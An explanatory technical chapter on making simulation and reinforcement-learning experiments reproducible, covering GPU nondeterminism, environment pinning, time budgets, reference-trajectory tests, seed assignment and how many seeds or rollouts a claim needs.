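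Library and compiler effects normally stay constant on one machine with one build of the software, but parallel execution can change the result from one run to the next. When many threads contribute to a shared total, a program may let each thread add its part as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions depends on scheduling. Graphics processors (GPUs) run thousands of threads at once and often work this way. They also often use single precision, which keeps only about seven digits. Some libraries offer a deterministic mode that fixes the order but is usually slower.

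### How fast a small error grows

Suppose two runs differ by $d_0$ at some moment. If nearby trajectories of the system separate at a steady rate $k$, the difference after a time $t$ is

$$d(t)=d_0\,e^{kt}, \qquad\text{so it reaches a size } d \text{ after}\qquad t=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{d}{d_0}.$$

A rounding error of $10^{-16}$ must grow by a factor of $10^7$, whose natural logarithm is 16.1, to reach $10^{-9}$, the tolerance of the cart's acceptance test. This takes about $16/k$ time units, and growing to 1 takes about $37/k$.

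For example, when the OpenAI Gym pendulum is near upright with its motor off, its angular acceleration is 15 times its angle from the vertical, so $k=\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9 per second. A difference of $10^{-16}$ would pass $10^{-9}$ after 4.2 seconds, or 83 steps of 0.05 seconds, and would reach order 1 after about 190 steps. The law applies only while the pendulum stays close to upright. A controller that holds it there pulls nearby trajectories together and makes $k$ negative.

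Errors grow much less in the cart. Drag multiplies any difference in velocity between two runs by 0.97 at each step, so if both runs apply the same actions, an initial velocity error of $10^{-16}$ shifts the position by at most about $3.2\times10^{-16}$. Each step adds new rounding errors, but over an 80-step episode they total less than $10^{-12}$. In free motion, the cart's error is therefore at least a thousand times smaller than its tolerance of $10^{-9}$.

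The exponential law assumes smooth motion, and a contact breaks that assumption. Suppose one run computes a position of exactly 8 for the cart and another computes a position $10^{-15}$ short of it. The first cart stops at the wall while the second keeps its velocity of about 5, so a single step has amplified the difference by a factor of more than $10^{15}$. Under continued thrust, the second cart hits the wall one step later, and both end up at rest in the same place. In the patch field, however, a point that only grazes a patch may freeze in one run and slide past in the other, and the two runs need not converge again.

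For a single cart such a near-tie is extremely unlikely, since the cart moves about half a unit per step and would have to land within $10^{-15}$ of the wall. With many colliding bodies, a tiny error can grow quickly without a near-tie. For example, suppose a small ball bounces between round posts of radius $R$ that are a distance $L$ apart. If the ball hits a post almost head-on but a distance $\delta$ to one side, its rebound angle changes by $2\delta/R$, so at the next post it is off by about $(1+2L/R)\,\delta$. With $L=10R$, each bounce multiplies the error by 21, and six bounces increase it from $10^{-16}$ to more than $10^{-9}$.

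Decisions in software can have the same effect as contacts. If the predicted returns of the cart planner's two best candidate sequences are equal to within rounding, the last digit determines which sequence the planner chooses, so a rounding difference can visibly change the push the cart receives.

### Seven GPU simulators with the seeds fixed

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect in seven simulators that researchers use to train robots. In the test scene, a steel ball rolls down a 20-degree slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, and the program records where the cubes lie after 5 seconds. Each run simulates 16 copies of the scene in parallel from identical starting conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran each simulator ten times on one workstation, with fixed random seeds and all task randomisation switched off.

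Their measure is the earth mover's distance, which pairs the cubes of one outcome with the cubes of another so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

$$W=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-x'_{\pi(i)}\rVert.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are positions on the horizontal plane and $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing them. To compare parallel copies within a run, they apply the formula to the 27 cubes of each pair of copies. To compare runs, they pool the 432 positions from all 16 copies in each run. They also staged the collision 16 times with real objects and measured how far each simulator's pooled result was from the real one.

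| Simulator | Between copies in one run (cm) | Between runs (cm) | From the real experiment (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.38 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 | 211.60 |

Three of the seven simulators gave different results from run to run. MuJoCo Warp's results differed on average by slightly more than the width of a cube. Madrona's figures are much larger, partly because its cubes had too little friction and kept sliding. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill gave the same results from run to run, but the 16 supposedly identical copies differed from one another. An experimenter who treats such copies as repeats of one episode would be measuring numerical noise, and an episode's outcome may depend on its place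 in the batch.

A rounding difference could plausibly grow this large in 5 seconds. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near the stack's position of 0.08 metres are about $7\times10^{-9}$ metres apart. An error of that size reaches 2 centimetres in 5 seconds if $k$ averages about 3 per second, which is less than the undriven pendulum's $k$ near upright. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to the order of floating-point operations on the GPU and to the contact solver, but they did not isolate either cause. After a tiny change, the solver can process contacts in a different order or stop iterating earlier. MJX and MuJoCo Playground both use the MuJoCo physics engine through the same numerical framework, JAX, yet only MJX repeated its results.

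An entry of 0.00 also means only that the average difference was below 0.005 centimetres, not that the results were bitwise identical. The pooled comparison ignores which copy produced which outcome, so the distance would still be zero if two copies had exchanged their results between runs. Repeatability doesn't imply accuracy either. ManiSkill came closest to the real collision although its copies disagreed, while Genesis repeated its results but was almost twice as far off. These results come from one scene on one graphics card, so they don't establish how repeatable or accurate any of these simulators would be on another task.

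### Training runs that coincide

Parallel simulation can be repeatable if the program controls the order of events. Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, normally exchanges messages with the learning program through separate middleware, and an action may arrive several physics steps late depending on how busy the computer is. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) runs the simulator and the learning program in one process. It applies the action, advances the physics by one step, repeats this as often as the task requires, and then reads the new state. Over 100 trials its trajectories were effectively identical, while those of the message-based version diverged between trials.

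Haridevan and colleagues then trained a controller to make a simulated drone hover. Five training runs with the same seed, each in its own process with eight parallel environments, lasted 500,000 steps and saved the network every 50,000. All five ended with a return of 18.43, and cryptographic hashes of the saved parameters matched at every checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit changes, so matching hashes are far stronger evidence of identical training than matching learning curves. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. Because the same-seed runs were identical, all of this variation can be attributed to the seeds rather than to uncontrolled execution, at least on the hardware that the researchers held fixed.

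Their guarantee covers state readings such as position and velocity, but not rendered camera images. The framework can also hand a batch to the learner as soon as some of the environments have finished. Which ones finish first depends on thread timing, so the learner may receive the data in a different order between runs. Haridevan and colleagues used batches of about a third of the environments in their speed tests. Anyone who trains that way should repeat the same-seed test with the batch size they intend to use.

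### The same packages on a second machine

In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) re-ran an experiment twice, once in a fresh software environment on the original machine and once on different hardware. The experiment compares four controllers on a simulated task in which a pusher moves a block to a goal position. Running each controller from 16 starting scenes gave 64 results. For the first re-run, Chen built a new Python environment and installed the original versions of 65 packages. All 64 results, all 2,192 commands sent to the pusher, and the saved numerical traces and images were identical to the originals.

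On a second machine with an Nvidia T4 graphics card, the 64 verdicts of success or failure matched again, but 38,383 of the 4,865,835 recorded values (about 0.8 per cent) lay outside the tolerance. The images differed in three of the 64 episodes, and one episode finished after 23 commands instead of 24. The packages, model weights, initial physical states and recorded random-generator states were all the same, so the difference arose during the computation. Chen could not find the cause. The two machines had different C libraries, operating-system kernels, graphics cards and releases of Python 3.12, and deterministic algorithms were off on both.

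Removing these differences one at a time can isolate the cause. Running one container image on both machines would give them the same Python and C library. Running on a single CPU thread would remove the graphics card as a difference. The first recorded value that differs also shows whether the physics, the neural network or the planner diverged first.

The cart experiment has evidence of bitwise replay only on the same machine. Aguilar Martín expects it on other machines too, but this has not been tested. The expectation is reasonable for the cart's motion, because plain Python performs each multiplication and addition separately and IEEE 754 fixes their rounding. It is weaker for the pendulum, which needs a sine, because the standard does not require a particular rounding for that function. A paper should label such an expectation as untested.

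### Version lists, lockfiles and containers

Researchers fix the software environment at three levels of strictness.

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version list | The release number of each named package | Packages the list omits, different builds of one release, the Python version unless stated |
| Hashed lockfile | Every package, including indirect dependencies, down to approved installation files | The C library, operating system, drivers and processor, and usually the exact Python release |
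| Container image | Python, the packages and the system libraries, together with their files | The kernel, the GPU driver and all hardware |

A version list is easy to read and often sufficient for a small simulation in plain Python. However, it doesn't distinguish between builds of the same release of a numerical package, which can be compiled for different processors or linked to different mathematical libraries.

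A lockfile with hashes stops the installer from accepting an altered file. But the lockfile may list several approved files for the same release, one for each platform, so two machines can both satisfy it and run different compiled code.

A container image packages the program with most of the operating system's files. Authors should identify the image by its digest, a hash of the contents, because a name such as "latest" can later point to a different image. They should also archive the image itself, because the recipe for building it usually downloads packages that may later change or disappear. Even an identical image can behave differently on two computers, because many numerical libraries check the processor type when they start and select instructions to suit it.

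None of these methods controls the thread scheduling that can make GPU results vary on a single machine. The program has to control it through its own settings, such as the number of threads, the numerical precision and the deterministic mode, and the released configuration should state these settings. If deterministic mode is too slow for the full sweep, the author can use it for one short run and compare the result with that of the fast version.

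### Budgets measured in seconds

A time limit makes an experiment's results depend on the computer's speed. If the cart's planner had 50 milliseconds per decision instead of a fixed number of candidates, and each candidate took 0.1 milliseconds, it would test 500 candidates on an idle machine and about 250 when another job took half the processor. The smaller search would tend to find worse plans. It would also leave the random generator at a different point in its sequence, so all later candidates would differ even with the same seed.

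In Chen's test, one of the planners spent 49.3 seconds planning on the original machine and 25.5 seconds on the second, for the same 725 commands. The first decision took 22.1 of the 49.3 seconds. Chen limited that planner by the number of plans it evaluated, so the delay had no effect on its search. A time limit could have cut the first decision short for reasons unrelated to the method being tested.

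Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, show how a time limit can distort a conclusion. Their program designs RNA sequences that should fold into given shapes. It proposes a sequence, checks it with the folding predictor pKiss, repairs it and tries again. At first they limited the search by elapsed time, and repeated executions with the same nominal seed gave different results. Over 24 executions covering several seeds, the number of designs that all three predictors confirmed ranged from 1 to 9 out of 60, with a mean of 3.3. They describe the noise between executions as about as large as the method's effect.

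They replaced the time cap with a limit of 150 calls to pKiss per target, and they seeded the random number generator inside the folding software before every attempt. After that, runs with the same seed were identical bit for bit. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the noise came from the time cap. They acknowledge that their first diagnosis was wrong.

The repeatable runs reversed one earlier finding. In the noisy experiments, breaking the target shape into simpler parts had seemed to contribute nothing. In the repeatable runs, removing that step lowered the average number of targets solved, by the program's own criterion, from 37.0 to 31.4 out of 60, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero.

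Searches with the same budget of calls can do different amounts of work, because a search that succeeds early stops early. Apart from the variant without any repair, the variants that Chen and colleagues compared used between 53 and 106 calls per target on average. Authors should report the calls made as well as the calls allowed. A time limit can still protect against a program that hangs, as long as the author reports every case that reaches it. In the same study, six programs written by language models ran under a limit of 20 seconds per target. Two never reached it, and their repeated executions were bitwise identical for all five seeds. The other four timed out on 19 to 32 of the 60 targets, so their success rates partly depend on the machine's speed.

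### A reference trajectory for every code change

A pinned environment protects against changes in the software the code depends on, but the author will also change the code itself. The standard protection is a reference trajectory, a short run whose output the author stores and compares with the output of a new run after every change.

1. Store the starting state and the full list of actions, so that the test does not depend on a planner. Thirty steps of full push to the right from rest, followed by ten to the left, cover free motion, the contact on step 26, rest against the wall and the departure from it.
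2. Add a rollout whose actions come from a fixed seed, to check the random generator. It should not replace the scripted rollout, since random rollouts seldom reach the wall.
3. Save every position, velocity and reward at full precision, in a fixed order and without dates or file paths. A printed value with six decimals would hide most numerical changes.
4. Compute a hash of the saved bytes, and keep both the hash and the trajectory with the code.
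5. Let the testing service rerun the trajectory after each change to the code and reject the change if the hash differs.

The hash shows that the output changed but not by how much, so the trajectory needs to be stored too. If someone rewrites the cart's velocity update as $0.97v+0.3a$, the algebra is the same but the last digits may differ, and the first discrepancy is around $10^{-16}$. If someone swaps the order of the updates, the position is wrong by 0.03 after one step. An author may accept the first change and store a new reference with a note of the reason, but the second would require new results for the whole paper.

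*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) applies such tests to a simulator in which one program attacks a computer network and three others defend it. The defenders read simulated security logs. Jankowski derives the times in those logs from the seed, because copying them from the computer's clock would give the defenders slightly different input on every run. The simulator also gives each episode its own random generator and resets every component that carries state from one step to the next.

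One test checks the fingerprint of a stored trajectory, and another hashes everything the programs can observe. The second test also alternates between two environments in one process and checks that neither affects the other. This can expose a shared random generator, which a test with a single environment would miss. Any code change must pass all 342 tests. Jankowski reports bit-for-bit replay for a fixed seed, though a stored trajectory can reveal faults only in the parts of the simulator it visits.

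### When to use a tolerance

Exact hashes suit a fixed container on a known type of machine. On other hardware, harmless rounding differences may change the hash, and some simulators cannot reproduce their output exactly. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied whether a language model's approval of an action still holds when a system carries it out. They ran each of five simulated environments twice with fixed seeds. They required bitwise identical results where the simulator supported them, and agreement within a fixed tolerance for simulators that run on the Java virtual machine and do not reproduce their floating-point output exactly. Hashes of the stored traces can still reveal whether the files were later altered.

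The tolerance must be larger than the rounding error that can build up during the test and smaller than the smallest mistake the test should catch. For the cart, $10^{-9}$ is far above the accumulated rounding error and far below the error from a wrong update order. For the undriven pendulum near upright, the same tolerance would start to fail correct programs after about 4 seconds. A looser tolerance would delay these failures, but the test would miss more real mistakes. A better test restarts from the stored state at every step and compares only the next state, as the cart's acceptance test does, so errors have no time to grow.

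Step-by-step comparison also has a limit, because a single step near a contact can turn a rounding error into a large difference. For GPU scenes with many collisions, researchers can instead compare distributions over many runs, using a measure such as the earth mover's distance. The tolerance for differences should be based on the spread between repeated runs of unchanged code.

Safety verdicts need a separate comparison. In one of the environments that Shraga and colleagues used, an action is admissible if packet loss is at most 0.10. Two runs with losses of 0.0999999 and 0.1000001 agree within a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ but receive opposite verdicts. The test should therefore compare verdicts exactly and list every case closer to the threshold than the numerical tolerance, because rounding alone could change those verdicts on another machine.

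## Assigning seeds and sizing a sweep

When the solver and software are fixed, most of the variation between runs comes from random numbers. An experimenter has to assign seeds so that anyone can repeat one run without repeating the rest of the sweep, and has to decide how many seeds are needed to support the claim. That number is easy to get wrong because twenty runs may provide only ten independent pieces of evidence.

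### A stream for each source of randomness

The simplest program creates one generator and draws every random number from it. Suppose the cart with a wall also received a random gust at each step, and the planner drew its candidate action sequences from the same generator. A planner that tests 200 candidates per decision would leave the generator at a different point from one that tests 100, so the two would face different gusts, and a difference in their results could come from the gusts rather than the planning. Even one extra random call in an unrelated function would change all the draws after it.

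The remedy is a separate generator, or stream, for each source of randomness. For a control experiment, the following division usually works.

| Stream | What it decides | What its seed depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Where the episode starts | Benchmark, episode number |
| Disturbance | Gusts, sensor noise, other traffic | Benchmark, episode number |
| Policy | Candidate plans, random exploration | Benchmark, episode number, and the algorithm if the algorithms differ |
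| Training | Initial network weights, order of the data, training episodes | Benchmark, method, training run |
| Evaluation | Which episodes test the finished policy | Benchmark, evaluation set |

Evaluation needs its own seeds so that the test does not repeat training episodes, but different seed numbers do not guarantee different episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving controllers by constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit. They evaluated the controllers in the MetaDrive simulator on seeds 10000 to 10049. MetaDrive maps every evaluation seed into its pool of 10,000 training scenarios, so they had no held-out scenarios and describe the results as in-distribution. The simulator can also draw new traffic at every reset regardless of the scenario seed, so they fixed the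 traffic and started a fresh simulator for every episode.

### Seeds from stable identifiers

Many programs number the runs as they start and use that number as the seed. On a parallel machine the starting order can change from day to day, and adding one wall position to the sweep shifts the seeds of all later runs. Computing each seed from a description of the run is safer.

```python
import hashlib
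import numpy as np

def stream(experiment, purpose, *identifiers):
    key = "|".join([experiment, purpose, *identifiers])
    digest = hashlib.sha256(key.encode("utf-8")).digest()
    seed = int.from_bytes(digest[:16], "big")
    return np.random.Generator(np.random.PCG64(seed))

for model in ["true", "no-wall"]:
    for i in range(20):
        start = stream("cart-v1", "start", "wall=8", f"episode={i}")
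        gusts = stream("cart-v1", "gusts", "wall=8", f"episode={i}")
        plans = stream("cart-v1", "plans", "wall=8", f"episode={i}")
        run_episode(model, start, gusts, plans)
```

The keys leave out the model's name, so the planner gets the same starts, gusts and candidate plans with either model. Leaving out `wall=8` too would reuse these episodes at every wall position.

The seed depends on the exact text of the key, so `wall=8` and `wall=8.0` produce unrelated seeds. The program should therefore take the text from the configuration file instead of formatting a number. Python's built-in `hash()` can't replace SHA-256, because by default it salts text differently in every process. The seed should also be long. If 100,000 streams have random 32-bit seeds, the chance that at least two share a seed is about 69 per cent, but it is negligible with the 128 bits used here.

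Aguilar Martín computes seeds with arithmetic instead. Episode $i$ has the seed $1000i$ in the sweeps and $900{,}000+1000i$ in the synthesis experiments, and sample $i$, a set of 40 rollouts, has the seed $10{,}000(i+1)$. These seeds do not depend on the order of the runs either, but their ranges can overlap, so they require bookkeeping that hashed keys do not. For example, episode 10 of a sweep has the same seed as the first synthesis sample. The offset of 900,000 prevents the planning episodes in the synthesis experiments from sharing a seed with any of the first 89 samples.

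Deriving random-looking details from an identifier also works for large data sets. In *Animarium*, Degli Esposti (2026) generated a synthetic population of 1.8 million people in eleven Italian municipalities. The program computes each person's name and biography deterministically from that record's identifier and attributes, so the order in which it processes the records does not affect them. Regenerating the whole population reproduced all 44 output files byte for byte.

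### What Python and NumPy guarantee

A stored seed is useful only if the library still generates the same numbers from it. Python's documentation guarantees that, across versions, the `random` module's `random()` method will keep producing the same sequence from the same seed, and that if a new seeding method is added, a compatible one will also be offered. These guarantees do not cover the module's other functions, so a new Python version may shuffle a list differently with the same seed.

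NumPy's developers guarantee that a bit generator such as PCG64 always produces the same random integers from a fixed seed. The `Generator` object converts these integers into uniform, normal or other values, but the developers may change the conversion in a new feature release. They may also change the bit generator that `default_rng` uses, so the code above specifies PCG64 explicitly. The sequence from the older `RandomState` interface is frozen, apart from bug fixes.

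An author should therefore record the library version with the seed and, if there are only a few draws, store the draws themselves. The cart's 20 starting positions fit on a few lines, and a reader who rewrites the simulation in another language can use them directly.

Many programs never set a seed. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, searched a large collection of code repositories and found an explicit seed in 8,303 files, about 2.7 per cent of those examined. Many of the other files may not use random numbers, so the figure does not measure how often code that uses them lacks a seed.

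### Running both methods on the same episodes

If $A$ and $B$ are the returns of two methods on one episode, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Running two methods on the same episodes lowers the variance of the difference between their returns by twice the covariance of those returns, provided the covariance is positive. When each method runs on its own random episodes, the covariance is zero. If both methods have variance $\sigma^2$ and their returns have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the paired difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, 20 paired episodes estimate the difference as precisely as 200 unpaired episodes per method. If one method does well on exactly the episodes where the other does badly, the covariance is negative and pairing increases the variance.

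Sharing the planner's candidates as well can remove the noise completely. Aguilar Martín gave the cart's planner a model with twice the true drag and found returns exactly equal to those with the correct model. If each model had been given different candidates, the comparison would have shown a small difference, and its cause would have been unclear.

The series reuses its episode seeds at every wall position, on every benchmark and with both types of planner. This makes the rows of a table easy to compare, but any chance effect of the seeds is repeated in every row. The planner with the true dynamics goes left and never touches the wall, so its average return of 17.77 at all seven wall positions is a single measurement. The 20 starting positions average −0.123, almost two standard errors from the expected 0 in the direction of the nearer reward. As a result, 17.77 is slightly above the 17.70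 that the best constant push would earn on average over all possible starts.

Some simulators don't allow episodes to be paired by seed. Tetteh and Fleming used Bullet Safety-Gym for a task in which a car has to reach a goal among hazards, but the simulator has no working way to seed its resets. They therefore treated its episodes as unpaired random draws and ran 200 per trained controller, compared with 50 in MetaDrive. If a simulator can save and restore its full state, an experimenter could instead store a set of starting states and load the same set for each method.

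The analysis of paired runs should treat each seed as one observation. *AllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents allocate tools, takes the difference between two methods within each seed, then resamples the seeds 10,000 times to obtain an interval, with the resampling seed set to 0. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, uses a sign-flip test. This test assumes that if the two methods are equivalent, the differences are symmetric about zero, so each could just as easily have had the opposite sign. That is a stronger condition than equal averages. The test calculates the total difference for every pattern of signs, then finds the share of totals at least as large as the observed one.

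### Twenty programs from ten samples

Seeds can also create unwanted dependence. The 20 wall-less cart programs from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are based on only ten samples because Aguilar Martín's formula for a sample's seed, $10{,}000(i+1)$, gives both language models the same seeds.

All 20 programs passed the acceptance test and sent the planner into the wall. If they are treated as 20 independent trials, the 95 per cent Wilson interval gives a lower bound of 0.84 on the chance that a wall-free sample leads to this failure. That bound is too high because the two models shared samples, so any peculiarity of one sample would have affected both. With ten independent samples, the bound is 0.72. Aguilar Martín calls the sharing a "design fact", marks the pooled bounds as resting on shared samples, and relies on the lower ones. But a reader who saw only "20/20 across both sizes" would overestimate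 the strength of the evidence.

Aguilar Martín only had to shift the sample index by 20 to repeat the GPT-5.4 run on fresh samples. Ten of the 20 new samples contained no contact, and all ten produced the same failure. Aguilar Martín made the same repair for the pendulum.

| Evidence | Cart: failures / separate samples | Cart: lower bound | Pendulum: failures / separate samples | Pendulum: lower bound |
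|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 / 10 | 0.72 | 9 / 9 | 0.70 |
| Both models, same samples | 20 / 10 | 0.84 (overstated) | 18 / 9 | 0.82 (overstated) |
| Both models, different samples | 20 / 20 | 0.84 | 15 / 15 | 0.80 |

The cart's repaired bound equals the overstated one only because the new block happened to contain ten samples without a contact. The pendulum's new block contained six, so its repaired bound is slightly lower than the pooled one. The repaired bounds also describe a mixture of the two models, since each model contributed different samples.

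The same problem affects a larger count in the preprint. When the sample did contain a contact, the GPT models wrote the exact rule for the cart or pendulum in 105 of 111 synthesis draws. Treating these draws as independent would give a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 0.89. But the 111 draws used only 36 different random streams, because changing the benchmark or the wall position did not change the seed. The models were right on every attempt for 30 of the 36 streams, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.94. Part of the drop comes from the stricter criterion, since one wrong program fails the whole stream.

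In general, suppose the runs come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent runs by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With two models per sample and a correlation of 1, 20 programs provide as much information as ten independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes that an agent writes to itself, reports a standard error of 0.056 assuming independent runs and 0.105 after allowing for shared seeds. The ratio is 1.86, so the experiment would need about 3.5 times as much data to reach the precision that the first figure suggests. With three seeds in the same study, the choice of language model seemed to account for almost all the variation, and the topic for 2 per cent. With six more seeds, the topic's share rose to 69 per cent.

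Counting by seed can give a narrower interval than counting by game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the play cost to games, with 120 games per seed for each method. The games under one seed share a synthesized program and a random stream, so the seed is the unit of analysis. The play cost over nine seeds was 0.154, with an interval from 0.135 to 0.173. Treating all 1,080 games per method as independent and unpaired would widen the interval to about 0.04 on either side, because it would lose the benefit of pairing.

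### How many rollouts find a rare event

Let $r$ be the probability that one random rollout contains an event, such as contact with the wall. The rollout misses the event with probability $1-r$. If $N$ rollouts are independent, the probability that they all miss it is the product of these probabilities,

$$P(\text{all miss})=(1-r)^N.$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the event at least once, this must be at most 0.05, which requires

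$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\approx\frac{3}{r}.$$

Aguilar Martín measured $r$ on 30,000 random rollouts for each position of the cart's wall.

| Wall position | $r$ | Chance that 40 rollouts all miss | Rollouts for a 95% chance of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3168 | 0.0000002 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.1352 | 0.003 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.0439 | 0.17 | 67 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.63 | 262 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.91 | 1,247 |

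The last figure is imprecise because only about 72 of the 30,000 rollouts touched the wall at position 10. The 95 per cent interval for $r$ runs from about 0.0019 to 0.0030, so the required number of rollouts could be between 1,000 and 1,600.

The formula agrees well with simulation. Aguilar Martín ran 300 acceptance tests of 40 rollouts each on a cart model without the wall. With the wall at 8, the model passed 66.7 per cent of the tests, and the formula predicted 66.2 per cent from a separate estimate of $r$. The synthesis experiment is a weaker check because it has only 40 separate samples. Of these, 20 missed the wall, while the formula predicts about 25, just inside the 95 per cent interval.

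The unit in this formula is the rollout. The 3,200 transitions in a sample aren't 3,200 independent chances to find the wall, because a cart that is far from the wall at one step is still far from it at the next. If an adaptive search chooses each rollout based on the earlier ones, $r$ changes from one rollout to the next. The probability of missing every time is then the product of the terms $1-r_i$, where $r_i$ is the probability that rollout $i$ hits the wall given that all earlier rollouts missed.

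Multiplying the miss probabilities of two hazards gives the probability of missing both only if contact with one is independent of contact with the other. In the patch field, a point that freezes at the near patch has less time to reach the far one, but a point that reaches the far patch has often passed close to the near one. Aguilar Martín found that the sign of the dependence changes with the positions of the patches. The safe method is to count the rollouts that touch either patch and use their share of all rollouts as $r$.

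If a program written from a wall-free sample always lacks the wall, the chance that such a program arises and also passes a second, independent acceptance sample is $(1-r)^{N_1+N_2}$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the two sample sizes. At position 10, another 40 rollouts would only reduce this chance from 0.91 to 0.83. Aguilar Martín compared this prediction with the measured rate in 39 sets of synthesis runs for the ring that replaces the wall in the follow-up. The prediction lay within the 95 per cent interval in every set, although small sets have wide intervals and so test it only weakly.

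### What zero violations establish

The same equation gives an upper bound when a system has completed $n$ independent runs without a violation. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Rates that would make the record less likely than 5 per cent can be excluded, which leaves

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean runs the bound is 2.95 per cent. The Wilson formula used for the cart's zero counts gives 3.7 per cent, mainly because it takes the upper end of a two-sided interval. Either is acceptable if the author states which formula was used. It takes 299 clean runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

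For learned controllers, the bound depends on whether we count episodes or training runs. One hundred clean episodes with a single trained controller support a bound for that controller only. They show very little about the training method, which might produce an unsafe controller under the next seed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. *GenoTrace* (2026), a study of watermarks in genome models, warns that a Wilson interval over pooled prompts does not capture the variation between training runs. If five training runs each complete 20 clean episodes, the upper bound on the share of training runs that yield an unsafe controller rests on at most five observations. The formula above gives 45 per cent, assuming that 20 episodes would have exposed an unsafe controller.

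### Three, five or ten training runs

The training seed can change the result of reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each group. The two curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for results from different algorithms.

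*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) tested how reliable conclusions from a handful of runs are. Agarwal and colleagues ran several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew subsets the size of a typical study. The summary scores varied enough between subsets to change the apparent ranking of algorithms. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The interquartile mean summarizes typical performance well, but a safety experiment should not rely on it alone, because the worst quarter may contain all the dangerous controllers.

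Recent safety work still uses few seeds, though some of it reports the consequences openly. Tetteh and Fleming trained each method with 3, 5 and 10 seeds on MetaDrive's Easy, Medium and Hard settings. They compared a standard constrained learner with a version that also receives a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Their main measure, the "catastrophe rate", is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds four times the budget.

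On Hard, this rate fell by 12.2 percentage points, from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. Tetteh and Fleming computed the interval for this reduction by resampling training seeds, and it ran from 3.2 to 21.8 points. If they had treated the 500 episodes per method as independent, the interval would have been about 6.9 to 17.5 points and looked much more precise.

They also trained a second set of controllers with the same effective configuration. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points on Easy, Medium and Hard. Four of the Hard seeds appeared in both sets, and on these the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the reported effect of the new method. If the seed had controlled all the randomness in training, the shared seeds would have produced identical controllers. GPU arithmetic can vary even with a fixed seed, but the cause can't be determined from these figures.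 Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the Hard result is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise. The new method did better on nine of the ten matched seeds, which supports the conclusion about direction.

The Easy result needs more caution because it comes from only three seeds per method. The new method's catastrophe rate was 18.7 points higher there, and the interval of 5.3 to 35.3 excludes zero, but a bootstrap over three runs can produce an interval that is too narrow. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if all three runs of one method are worse than all three of the other.

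### Choosing the number of seeds

The right number depends on the claim, and an author should calculate it before starting the sweep.

1. Identify the largest source of shared luck, such as a training run, a synthesis sample or a starting state. Count these as the observations.
2. For a rare event, estimate $r$ from a pilot run and use about $3/r$ rollouts. If the pilot finds no events, use the smallest rate that would matter.
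3. For a proportion, decide how wide the interval may be. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses the worst-case formula $n\ge0.96/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is half the width of a 95 per cent interval. An error of 10 points either way takes 96 independent trials, and an error of 5 points takes about 385.
4. For a paired comparison, estimate the standard deviation $s$ of the differences from a pilot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5 per cent level, plan for about $8s^2/\delta^2$ pairs.
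5. Check that the planned test can reach the required level at all. A two-sided sign-flip test on $n$ pairs cannot give a p-value below $2/2^n$, which is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.06 for five and 0.002 for ten.

Researchers often add evaluation episodes instead of training seeds because episodes take less compute. This helps only until the variation between training runs dominates. In the Hard results of Tetteh and Fleming, the interval extends about 9.3 points either side of the estimate, with ten controllers per method and 50 episodes each. By a rough calculation, unlimited episodes with the same controllers would reduce this to about 7.6 points, whereas ten more controllers per method at 50 episodes each would reduce it to about 6.6.

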